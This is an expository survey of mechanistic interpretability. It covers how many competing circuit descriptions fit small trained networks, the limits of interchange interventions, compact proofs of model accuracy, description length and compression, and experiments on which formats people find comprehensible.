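Suppose a researcher deletes h1 and h2. The remaining sum, p + q, still gives the right answer for all four inputs, and the researcher reports that the network computes "a without b, or b without a". A second researcher deletes p and q, finds that h1 − 2·h2 also gives the right answers, and reports "at least one, but not both". Six of the fifteen possible selections of units compute XOR.

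### Counting the descriptions that pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted competing descriptions of the same trained network. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively and trained them on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all zeros and ones. Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each.

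They first looked for circuits by deleting parts of the network in every possible combination, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. A reading was valid if a unit's activations could be divided into zeros and ones that followed from the gates before it. Each circuit had about 536 valid readings on average. So many are possible because the boundary between 0 and 1 can often be drawn in more than one place. If a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on, the unit is an OR gate with the boundary at 0.5 and an AND gate with the boundary at 1.5. Later units may be compatible with either reading.

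The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for units that behaved like its variables under interchange interventions. They tried only two of the 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could implement. Both fitted the network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. Together, the searches in both directions found 45,702 descriptions of a network with six hidden units.

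Larger networks had more valid descriptions. As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one valid description of its circuits. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of descriptions, but only up to about four functions. The researchers had expected a reduction because a network that computes more functions has less spare capacity.

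These networks are tiny, so the researchers also trained a larger one to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search all of it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

The counts overstate how many different algorithms fit, because they include the same algorithm in different places. The circuit search also used a weak test, which deleted everything outside a circuit at once and checked only whether the circuit gave the right answers. Drori's search found circuits that misdescribed a model in this way. But the weak test can't explain the whole result, because the search that started from algorithms left the network complete and changed its activations, and it still couldn't distinguish between the two formulas.

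### A translation that contains the answers

Interchange interventions need a translation between the network's activations and the variables of the proposed algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this translation can be any reversible function, however complicated, then any algorithm that solves a task perfectly matches any network that solves it. This makes interchange interventions almost useless as a test when the translation is unrestricted.

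The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- At every layer, some activations would lead to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers.

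The translation starts by recoding a layer's activations so that each number in the code identifies the entire input. This is possible because different inputs always produce different activations. For XOR, the four inputs could have the codes (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). The first number alone then determines the input, and therefore "at least one is on" or any other variable an algorithm might use.

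Interchange interventions create combinations that don't occur in ordinary runs. Suppose (1, 1) stands for both inputs off and (2, 2) for only a on. To test the algorithm "at least one, but not both", we take the first variable from the second run and leave everything else as it was in the first, which gives (2, 1). The algorithm now outputs yes, because the first variable indicates that at least one input is on and the unchanged part still indicates that they aren't both on. The translation can therefore map (2, 1) to any unused activations that make the network output yes.

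This example has 16 possible codes, and the translation has to make such a choice for the 12 that mix two inputs. There are always enough activations, even for infinitely many texts, because there are more real numbers than items in any numbered list. The network then passes every test, but only because the translation already contains the algorithm's answers.

A proof that such a translation exists doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn translations from data, using Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the other person's name. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B, and it answers with the name that appeared only once. The researchers measured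 interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

With a flexible translation, the match between the algorithm and the model reached 100% for models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The algorithm also matched models with 31 and 70 million parameters that couldn't do the task even after training. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most flexible translation matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly at every step, including the first.

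Linear translations, which can only rotate the space of activations, gave more sensible results. Their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Allowing only linear translations isn't a complete solution, though, because networks don't always encode variables linearly. Haiku's character count, for instance, lies on a curve. Researchers who make this restriction may miss variables that the network uses, but if they allow any translation, they may find variables that it doesn't have. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and say they know of no principled way to decide how complicated a translation should be.

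The choice of translation can also change conclusions about where a network stores something. In another experiment, a small network was given two pairs of inputs and had to decide whether the inputs were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The variables for the two comparisons were much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones with linear translations, but equally easy to find in all three layers with flexible translations.

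One result suggests that testing a translation on new names could solve this problem. When the researchers learned a flexible translation from texts with one set of names, it failed on texts with another set because it had picked up something about the particular names.

### A dispute about multiplying permutations

Two research teams disagreed in this way about networks they had trained on the same task. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to multiply permutations of five items. A permutation rearranges the items, and the product ab is the result of doing b first and then a. These permutations form a mathematical group, which means that the product of any two is also in the set and each has an inverse that undoes it. There are 120 of them, so the network has to choose among 120 answers.

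Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks turn permutations into matrices and multiply them. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the experiment and concluded that the networks sort permutations into sets and check which sets the product belongs to. Both methods are easier to follow with three items, which have only six permutations.

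**Matrices.** Place the items at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each permutation then either rotates the triangle or reflects it, and we can write this movement as a 2 × 2 matrix, ρ(a). Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the product: ρ(a)·ρ(b) = ρ(ab). Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation of the group. The network gives each possible answer c the score

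score(c) = tr(ρ(a)·ρ(b)·ρ(c⁻¹)) = tr(ρ(abc⁻¹))

where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c and tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If c is the right answer, c⁻¹ undoes ab, the triangle ends up where it started, and the trace is 2. If c is wrong, what remains is either a rotation by a third of a turn, with a trace of −1, or a reflection, with a trace of 0. The right answer therefore always gets the highest score.

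The permutations that leave item 1 in place form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the full one. Multiplying all its members by the same permutation gives a coset, such as the set of all permutations that move item 1 to place 2. A network can compute whether ab (b followed by a) moves item 1 to place 3 from just two places, the one b moves item 1 to and the one a moves to place 3. If these are the same, ab moves item 1 to place 3.

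A single sum can make this comparison. Suppose places 1, 2 and 3 have the values 2, 0 and −2. The sum takes the value of the place where b puts item 1 and subtracts the value of the place that a moves to place 3. If b swaps 1 and 2, and a swaps 2 and 3, both are place 2, so the difference is 0 − 0 = 0 and the product moves item 1 to place 3. If a swaps 1 and 3 instead, the difference is 0 − 2 = −2, and the product doesn't move item 1 to place 3. A ReLU would turn this −2 into 0, so the network needs a second neuron that computes the opposite difference. If both neurons are inactive, the product belongs to the coset of permutations that move item 1 to place 3. Enough such facts about where the items go identify the product.

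### Why both accounts had good evidence

Chughtai and colleagues had strong evidence that the network used the matrices. Two representations accounted for almost all the variance in the weights that encode the two permutations. When they removed the part of the hidden layer's activity that matched the larger representation's ρ(ab), the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than guessing (about 4.8). When they replaced the neurons' activity with the exact entries of the matrices, the loss fell by 70%.

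But a network that used cosets would probably pass these tests too. In the example with three items, let v1, v2 and v3 be arrows of length 1 from the centre of the triangle to its corners. The matrix ρ(b) turns v1 into the arrow for the place where b moves item 1. The dot product of that arrow with v3 is 1 if b moves item 1 to place 3, and −0.5 if it doesn't. This number is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(b), so the facts about cosets are easy to read from the matrix. Removing ρ(ab) from the network's activity therefore removes the facts about where ab moves each item, whichever method the network uses.

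The two accounts do make different predictions about the inputs to single neurons. Two permutations can both move item 1 to place 2 and still have different matrices. Most weighted sums of the matrix entries would distinguish them, but a neuron that sorts by coset would treat them alike. Stander and colleagues found that almost every neuron's input took only a few distinct values, which matched the cosets of a subgroup. The matrix account allows this pattern but doesn't predict it.

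The two accounts coincide for some neurons. Every permutation is even or odd, according to the number of swaps it takes. The simplest representation assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones, and these two sets are also the two cosets of a subgroup. Both groups of researchers found neurons devoted to this distinction.

Later work has developed both accounts. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) uses representations to study which features give a network the largest margin between the right answer and its closest rival. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) analyses functions that fit both accounts, because they are constant on cosets and also weighted sums of the entries of one representation's matrices. This is what one would expect if the two accounts described the same neurons at different levels of detail. The matrices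 describe what information the neurons carry, and the cosets give more detail about how each neuron computes it.

Stander and colleagues saw a more serious disagreement and concluded from it that it is extremely difficult to be confident in an interpretation, even with a tiny network and a task that mathematicians understand completely.

### Stricter tests and shorter descriptions

One reply to these results is to test descriptions more strictly, as Bushnaq and colleagues do when they remove supposedly unneeded parts in any combination. In the network with four hidden units, this test rules out the description based on p and q alone. If we remove h2 but leave h1, the output for two active inputs is 2, and the network wrongly answers yes. The description based on h1 and h2 passes, because the answers stay right whether we remove p, q, both or neither.

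However, p, q and h2 together also pass the stricter test, so it still leaves more than one description. We could choose the shorter one, h1 and h2, but someone who believed it would expect the network to stop answering yes without h1. In fact, p and q would keep all its answers right.

A stricter standard for the output works better here. If we require the original outputs of 2 and 0, rather than just the right answers, only the complete set of four units passes. The network computes XOR in two ways at once and adds the results, so each of the two researchers had found half of the correct description. Bushnaq and colleagues compare outputs by KL divergence, which is stricter in the same way, although their own division didn't fully meet that standard. They also note that calling the parts a network's true mechanisms assumes that networks outside toy examples have such mechanisms.

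Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can decide between competing descriptions. It seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation because it has one more node, and in their experiments the simplicity criterion still left more than one description. They see more promise in requiring an explanation either to account for everything in the network, including why the parts it leaves out don't matter, or to pass several kinds of test.

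### Accepting more than one description

Another reply is that a network doesn't need a single correct description. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. Physicists use whichever is more convenient. Interpretability researchers could likewise judge a description by whether it helps people predict or control a network.

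This works well if people say what the description is for. Either description of the four-unit network is enough to predict its answers but not to edit it, because if someone deletes the units in one description, the other half of the network still gives the same answers. An explanation that supports predictions about ordinary inputs may therefore be useless, or even dangerous, to someone who wants to remove a behaviour.

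### Whether descriptions stay the same across training runs

If a description reflects the network and not the researcher's choices, repeating the analysis on the same network should give a similar result, so this repetition tests the method. If researchers repeat the training as well, the result may differ because the new network works differently.

Chughtai and colleagues repeated the training 50 times. They interpreted all the networks as using the same general algorithm, but the networks differed in which representations they used and how many. Most used two, usually the simple one for even and odd and one with 4 × 4 matrices, but some used more. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained networks on other groups. A description that named the representations would therefore be wrong for many of these networks, though in the researchers' view "it multiplies matrices" would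 describe them all.

The decompiled programs followed the same pattern. The program that Huang, Bakalova and colleagues extracted for finding the most frequent character stayed the same across networks whose graphs differed, but on the string-copying task, some equally successful networks yielded no program. More detailed descriptions are less likely to carry over to another network, so matching programs are weaker evidence about each network's inner workings than matching graphs would be.

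The main evidence that parameter components are stable is that their number hardly changed when Bushnaq and colleagues allowed for many more. But two runs could produce the same number of components and still split the weights differently, so a stronger test would match the components from separate runs one by one.

### Choosing between two descriptions of a given network

To settle a dispute about one network, researchers need an experiment for which the rival descriptions predict different results. For the permutation networks, they could take a neuron that seems to respond to where b moves item 1, and replace b with another permutation that moves item 1 to the same place. If the neuron's input changes, the coset description is wrong for that neuron.

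The experiment is only informative if the researchers fix the translation between the network and each description beforehand. They can learn the translation from one set of inputs and test it on others that differ in some important way, such as texts with new names. They can also run the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network. If the description fits the untrained copy equally well, the fit comes from the procedure rather than from what the network learned.

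If two descriptions agree on every experiment anyone can think of, people can use either one for the inputs and changes those experiments covered.

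## How long a faithful description must be

When several descriptions of a network are accurate, people usually prefer the shortest. But a trained network may have no accurate description that is short enough to read. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suspect that most networks that do complicated things have no such description.

The code that defines and trains an image-recognition network takes fewer than 100 lines, and students learn to understand it in a course. The trained network has millions of weights. Researchers can look up every weight and run any experiment they like, yet Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels able to explain how such a network recognises a cat.

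Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a similar list for Go, and any short list leaves out a great many rules that would each improve play further. They expect networks with a broad range of human skills to be even harder to compress than a network that only plays Go.

Their main reason is that the world is full of facts that don't follow from anything simpler. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and a famous song mentions red ones. A network that learns these facts has to store them, so a complete description of the network has to include them.

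Lillicrap and Kording also note that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a 2012 benchmark for classifying photographs, below about 100,000 free parameters, and that people couldn't read even the compressed networks. This figure records what compression methods had achieved by 2019, not a proven minimum, and they pointed to a possible exception. It also concerns smaller networks for computers to run, not descriptions for people to read. More recent work has not made the list of numbers much shorter. The parameter components that Bushnaq and colleagues found in a small language model in 2026 take up roughly as much space as the original weights.

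### Long descriptions that people can understand

A description can be impossible to shorten and still be easy to understand. Suppose a network recognises 1,000 randomly chosen strings of 20 binary digits, using one hidden unit for each. No rule generates the strings, so a complete description has to include all of them. But "it checks whether the input is on this list" explains how the network works, and a reader with the list can predict every answer.

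A reader can look up one fact about balloons without knowing the rest. A long description is much harder to use if its entries interact, as the rules of good play in Go do, because the value of a move depends on the rest of the board. For a language model, it therefore matters more how much of the model resembles a list of separate facts, and how much resembles Go, than the description's total length.

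Short descriptions can also be useless to a reader. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) conclude that explanations are compressions that help people understand. For example, one equation and the starting conditions are enough to reproduce every position of an ideal pendulum. A zip file is also shorter than the original, but it doesn't obviously help anyone understand the contents.

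Ayonrinde and Jaburi also worry about "alien concepts", which matter to a network's computation but can't be translated into terms that people can grasp. Such a concept would be a barrier to understanding even in a very short description. They call the opposite view explanatory optimism. Its weak form is that people could understand most of what matters in a network, given enough time, good explanations and memory aids. They offer no arguments for this conjecture but think mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless some version of it is true.

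### Turning a network into a decision tree

Translating a network into a more familiar form can make its description much longer. For example, every ReLU network is equivalent to a decision tree. Each hidden unit is either off and outputs 0, or on and passes on its total unchanged. Once we know which units are on, the network's output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The tree tests whether each unit's total is positive and has a separate formula of this kind at the end of every branch.

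The small XOR network gives this tree:

| Sum of the inputs, a + b | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | Off | Off | 0 |
| Above 0 and up to 1 | On | Off | a + b |
| Above 1 | On | On | 2 − (a + b) |

For this network, the translation is a clear improvement. With the tree, a reader can get the right output for any pair of numbers by answering at most two questions, and can see that the output rises and then falls.

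A description with one branch for each pattern of on and off hidden units can become too long to read, because n units have up to 2ⁿ patterns. Ten units can have 1,024 patterns, and 30 units can have 1,073,741,824. Reading that many branches at one per second would take 34 years.

Many networks have fewer patterns than this. In the XOR network, h2 can't be on while h1 is off, so only three of the four patterns occur. If 30 units in a single layer read the same two inputs, each unit divides the plane of possible inputs with a straight line. Thirty lines create at most 466 regions, so at most 466 patterns occur.

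But some very simple networks reach the maximum. Suppose a network has 30 inputs, and each of its 30 hidden units reads one of them:

output = max(0, x1) + max(0, x2) + … + max(0, x30)

This network adds up the positive inputs. Every pattern of on and off can occur, and each has its own formula because it adds up a different set of inputs. The tree therefore needs all 1,073,741,824 end points, but 60 weights of 1 or the sentence "add up the positive numbers" would describe the same function.

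The tree can still explain a single output with 30 answers, but even those are harder to follow in a network with several layers. Whether a later unit is on depends on a weighted sum of the inputs, and the weights change with the answers to earlier questions.

### Short forms and quick answers

Computer scientists have studied this kind of trade-off for logical formulas. In knowledge compilation, they translate a formula once, perhaps slowly, into a form that lets a computer answer many questions about it quickly. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) compares more than a dozen forms by their length and by which questions a computer can answer quickly with each.

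Suppose a machine has 40 switches in 20 pairs, and at least one switch in each pair must be on. These conditions take 20 lines to write. Each pair has three allowed settings, so a list of all the machine's allowed settings has 3²⁰, or 3,486,784,401, entries. A computer can go through this list once to count the allowed settings or find one with some further property. The conditions also make such questions easy, but only because no switch belongs to two pairs. When conditions involve three or more switches and overlap, nobody knows a method that always finds out quickly whether any setting satisfies them all.

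Some forms, such as decision diagrams, are compact and convenient for particular formulas. A decision diagram is a decision tree whose branches can rejoin. To determine whether an odd number of 20 inputs are on, a tree needs 1,048,576 end points. A diagram needs only 39 questions, because it can merge all the branches where an odd number of inputs have been on so far, and all those where an even number have, which gives the two states of the parity machine. *The Language of Search* (2011) explains that a computer can also check very quickly whether two diagrams represent the same formula, if their questions are in the same order.

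Unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false, no form of description can keep every formula reasonably short and also allow a quick check of whether a simple statement follows from it. Darwiche and Marquis cite this older result and describe a series of restrictions, such as asking about the inputs in a fixed order, that make more questions easy to answer. Under standard assumptions, each restriction also makes some formulas much longer. Darwiche and Marquis advise deciding which questions matter and then choosing the shortest form that makes them quick to answer.

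Darwiche and Marquis distinguish forms that people can read and write from forms that computers can query. They note that the most powerful forms for computers aren't suitable for people to interpret directly, so a form that gives quick answers isn't necessarily readable.

### How hard it is to explain one answer

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, apply similar reasoning to trained models. They call one kind of model more interpretable than another if a computer can answer questions about its decisions more easily. Their example is an automatic system that rejects a paper submitted to a journal. The writer might ask for the smallest change that would get the paper accepted, the smallest set of facts about it that guaranteed its rejection whatever else it contained, or the share of papers with certain properties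 that the system accepts.

The researchers studied models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no. In this table, "quick" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means nobody knows a quick method and most computer scientists believe none exists.

| Question | Decision tree or diagram | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that alters the answer? | Quick | Quick | Hard |
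| What is the smallest set of facts that settles the answer? | Hard | Quick | Harder still |
| Does a given set of facts settle the answer? | Quick | Quick | Hard |
| How many inputs with given properties get a yes? | Quick | Hard | Hard |

It is easy to answer questions about a linear model's output because each input has a fixed weight. Suppose a model answers yes if 5a + 3b + c is at least 6, and all three inputs are on, for a total of 9. We consider the inputs with the largest weights first. Turning off a lowers the total to 4, so one change is enough to change the answer. If we know only that a is on, the total could be as low as 5, so the answer could still be no. If we know that a and b are both on, the total is at least 8, so these two facts are enough to guarantee a yes.

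These questions are harder to answer for networks because a network can encode any logical formula. The unit max(0, a + b − 1) from the XOR network outputs 1 only when both inputs are on, so it computes "and", while max(0, 1 − a) computes "not". Combining enough of these units gives a network of similar size to the formula. A quick method for answering these questions about every network would therefore also solve problems that computer scientists believe have no quick solution.

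These results support the common view that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than networks, but they don't mean that researchers should convert networks into trees. The time a method takes depends on the size of the model, so a method that takes one step per branch counts as quick but still takes a billion steps on a tree with a billion branches. Even in a small tree, finding the smallest set of facts that settles an answer is hard in general.

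Barceló and colleagues show, under a further unproven assumption, that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, if the weights have limited precision. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) studies models that combine the votes of several smaller ones. Some questions about such a model become much easier to answer when it has only a few decision trees, but having only a few linear models doesn't help in the same way.

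All of this concerns the worst case, and questions about a particular trained network may be much easier to answer. Barceló and colleagues' definition measures the work a computer has to do to find an explanation, and they don't claim that it captures what interpretability means to people. A person might still struggle to use the explanation the computer finds.

### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

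The length of a proof about a network's accuracy can also measure how well researchers understand the network. They can prove exactly how often it is right by running it on every possible input, which requires no understanding. If they know how the network works, they should be able to check fewer cases, which makes the proof shorter.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this with 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLPs. The transformers read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, they were right on 99.92% of the 16,777,216 possible inputs.

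The attention head gives more attention to larger numbers, almost regardless of their order, and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so on the input 5, 20, 40, 39, the head gives about 77% of its attention to 40 and nearly all the rest to 39.

The researchers wrote 102 kinds of proof that use different amounts of this explanation. Three of them show the pattern:

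| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | About 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of attention and copying | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof works because attention produces a weighted average. If the model is right on all the simpler inputs that contain only 40, 39 and 5, or only 40, 39 and 20, it must also be right on the input above.

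The shortest proof guarantees much less than the model's real accuracy because the explanation isn't exact. For example, it treats attention as depending only on the size of each number, though other things have small effects too. The proof has to assume that everything it leaves out does as much damage as possible. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be better for models whose attention came closer to depending on size alone. A proof can therefore test both how much the researchers understand, through its length, and how faithful their explanation is, through its guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes such proofs as a way to assess causal explanations produced by any other method.

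So far, this approach has worked only for small models. The main obstacle is the way in which worst-case errors build up from layer to layer. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives a formula for the largest possible error after layer ℓ:

ε_ℓ = K_ℓ · ε_(ℓ−1) + t_ℓ

K_ℓ is the largest factor by which layer ℓ can multiply an existing error, and t_ℓ is the new error the layer adds. If every layer can double an error and adds 0.1, the upper limit on the total error is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and 0.7 after three. After twelve layers it is 409.5, which is too large to be useful, even if the actual errors mostly cancel out.

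Researchers also had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* shows how they could in principle build these proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features to reconstruct several layers. The guarantees from such proofs are useless for a complete model, but not for a single MLP layer.

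Some of the error arises because several features affect the same neuron. In a story model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature supplied on average about 30% of a neuron's total input from features. A training penalty raised this share to 80%, but also raised the error in reconstructing activations by 20%. With a weaker penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer preserved 63% of the performance that the full set of features recovered, compared with 10% without a penalty. Features trained with such a penalty should make shorter proofs possible, but they don't yet give a useful guarantee for the whole model.

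*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses automatic verification software to find circuits with provable guarantees. This method has a similar limit, because the software can't yet handle the most advanced models.

A network may have a short explanation even if it has no short proof. Gross and colleagues suspect that even when experiments show that small errors don't build up, there is often no short reason why. They suggest that researchers might estimate what typically happens instead of proving what must happen. Such estimates would be enough for many predictions but would protect less against rare failures.

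### Activations, weights and computation

A description of what a network does on one input can also be short even when a description of the whole network is long. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish three things that researchers might want to describe briefly. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders give short descriptions of activations, and parameter decomposition gives short descriptions of the weights that matter on a particular input. But researchers ultimately want a short description of the computation that turns inputs into outputs.

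The network that recognises 1,000 random strings shows how these goals differ. At most one hidden unit is active on any input, so one entry is enough to describe the activations. That unit has 20 input weights, a bias and an output weight, so only 22 numbers matter for that input. Both descriptions are short, but a description that covers every input must list all 1,000 strings.

The network that adds up positive numbers has the opposite problem. When half of its inputs are positive, 15 of its 30 units are active, and the list of active units changes whenever an input changes sign. The rule "add up the positive numbers" is five words long and stays the same for every input.

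Bushnaq and colleagues would prefer to measure how simple each part's computation is, but they say that no principled general measure exists.

### Trading length for faithfulness

Any description of a large network that people can read will leave something out, and how much it can safely leave out depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept larger errors than someone who wants to guarantee its safety. Ayonrinde and Jaburi endorse a principle they call Dmitry's Koan, which says that people can interpret a network only at a chosen level of precision, and they add that people also have to choose how to measure precision.

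Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that one decomposition could offer several levels of detail. A reader could start with the few parts that affect the output most and add others until the description matched the model completely. They think it is usually worth leaving out parts that matter only in extremely rare cases, because the description gets much shorter and still predicts almost everything. Leaving these parts out is reasonable for most purposes, but not for someone looking for rare and dangerous behaviour.

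We can compare descriptions fairly by adding the length of each one to the length of a list of its mistakes. Suppose a network answers a million yes-or-no questions, so a plain list of its answers takes 1,000,000 bits. A rule of 1,000 bits that is right 99% of the time leaves 10,000 mistakes. Identifying one question in a million takes about 20 bits, so the rule and its corrections take about 201,000 bits. A rule of 50,000 bits that is right 99.9% of the time leaves only 1,000 mistakes, so its complete description is shorter, at about 70,000 bits, even though the rule itself is longer.

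To show that a large language model has a short description, researchers would have to measure this total for the whole model at several levels of accuracy. The total would have to include any error terms and every feature or part in the catalogue, not just those used on an average token. Researchers would also have to test the description on new text and on altered versions of the model.

It would be useful to compare the description with an ordinary neural network of the same length, trained to imitate the model. If the network matched the model as closely as the description does, the description would be no shorter than what ordinary compression can achieve, and its only possible advantage would be that people could read it.

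The most informative measurement might be how the description's length grows as it covers more kinds of text. If ten times as much varied text required only a slightly longer description, a limited set of rules would account for most of what the model does. If the length grew in proportion, the model would be closer to Lillicrap and Kording's picture of Go, or to a very long list of facts. Length can't distinguish between the last two, so researchers would also have to check whether people can use one part of the description without reading the rest.

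## Which forms people understand when tested

No published experiment seems to have shown people the same network as weights, a feature graph, a program and a summary in words, and asked the same questions about each. The closest evidence comes from older research on diagrams and programming notations, and from tests of much simpler models.

### Diagrams and sentences

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader could infer everything in each from the other. Such representations are also computationally equivalent if the same things are quick and easy to infer from both. Marr's numerals for thirty-seven are informationally equivalent but not computationally equivalent.

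Their first example is a physics problem with two weights, three pulleys and some ropes. The first weight hangs from one end of a rope that runs over pulley A. If it weighs 1, each side of the rope pulls A down with a force of 1, for a total of 2. A hangs from a second rope, so that rope's tension is 2. The second rope runs over pulley B and under pulley C, so it pulls C up with a force of 4. C and the other end of the first rope together hold the second weight, which must therefore weigh 5.

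Each step of reasoning combines facts about things that touch each other. A drawing puts these facts in one place, and the next step usually starts right beside it. In a list of sentences they may be far apart, so the reader has to search again at each step. The same applies to a network. If a list gives 100 connections in random order, a reader tracing a path of five connections looks through about 50 entries for each one, or about 250 in all. In a drawing, the reader follows five lines.

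People also recognise things in one form that they miss in another. A curve or a sudden jump is obvious on a graph but not in a table of the same coordinates. How well people understand a form also depends on their training. Larkin and Simon point out that Serbs and Croats speak nearly identical languages but have great trouble reading each other's newspapers, because one is in Cyrillic and the other in Roman script. Physics students who haven't learned to draw inferences from diagrams find them largely useless. Someone who has spent years with attribution graphs is therefore a poor judge of how clear they are to others.

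Waszek (2022), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, notes that Larkin and Simon based their explanation on a computer model. The model explains why a diagram might be easier to use, but it doesn't measure how people perform. It also compares forms that contain the same information, while most descriptions of networks differ in the information they contain. If people do badly with a sentence and well with a program, the sentence may be hard to use, or it may not contain the answer.

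### Different questions suit different notations

In *Comprehension and Recall of Miniature Programs*, Gilmore and Green (1984) tested 40 people who had never programmed on short programs written in one of four notations. Two notations were procedural, listing what to do in order, and two were declarative, listing the conditions for each action.

A procedural program for getting to work might be: "Is it raining? If so, take the bus. If not, is it before eight? If so, walk. If not, cycle." A declarative version would be: "Take the bus when it rains. Walk when it is dry and before eight. Cycle when it is dry and eight or later." The procedural version makes it easy to find out how someone travels on a dry morning at nine, because the reader just follows the questions, while the declarative version makes it easier to find out when someone cycles.

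Participants did best when the notation matched the question, and neither notation was better for both kinds of question. Matching still helped when people answered from memory, which suggests that they hadn't translated the programs into a common mental language. When the notation didn't match the question, visual cues to the missing kind of information helped. Later experiments with programs drawn as diagrams haven't always found the expected pattern, so other things matter too.

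A state machine should make it easier to predict what a network will do after a given string than to find which strings produce a given behaviour, because finding the strings means following the arrows backwards. Someone auditing a network for dangerous behaviour usually starts from the behaviour and wants to find the inputs that cause it.

Readers' understanding of a program also depends on what they do with it. Pennington (1986) studied whether 80 professional programmers thought of a program mainly in terms of the order of its steps or its goals. At first, they thought mainly in terms of the order of the steps. After some of them had modified a longer program, they did better on questions about its purpose and data flow. An experiment that tests people immediately after they read a description might therefore miss much of what they would learn by using it.

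### Tables, trees and rules

In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) gave 51 graduate students simple machine-learning models for decisions such as whether to grant a loan. The models took the form of decision tables, binary trees or rules. Some of the rules were oblique, meaning they compared a weighted sum with a threshold, much as a unit in a neural network does. The students classified cases and answered questions about the models. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables, which most of them also found easiest to use.

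The tables in this experiment grouped cases by their conditions and were small enough to read at a glance, so the result doesn't extend to large models. Even within the experiment, people did worse as the models got bigger.

Other kinds of complexity besides size also slow readers. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, varied several kinds separately in experiments with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The models were lists of rules about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted a model's answer, checked a suggested answer, or decided whether a change to the input would make a suggested answer right or wrong.

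Newly defined concepts slowed people the most. For example, a model might define "feverish" as "hot and shivering" and then use the word in its rules. People tended to answer more slowly when a concept was named and defined on its own line than when the rules spelled out its conditions each time, presumably because they had to look up the definition. Longer rule lists also took more time, but repeating the same conditions in several rules made little difference.

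Naming a network's parts may save time for a reader who will use the names often, but a reader with one question about one input has to learn the names first. In an attribution graph with 50 labelled features, the reader has to learn 50 concepts before following a single path.

A clear model can also make people worse at noticing mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants could see how it weighted those facts, while others saw only its predictions.

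People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its advice more closely when it was good. People who saw a model's weights were also less able to detect and correct its large errors, such as a great overestimate of the price of an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspect information overload, since people busy with the weights may not have noticed how odd the apartment was.

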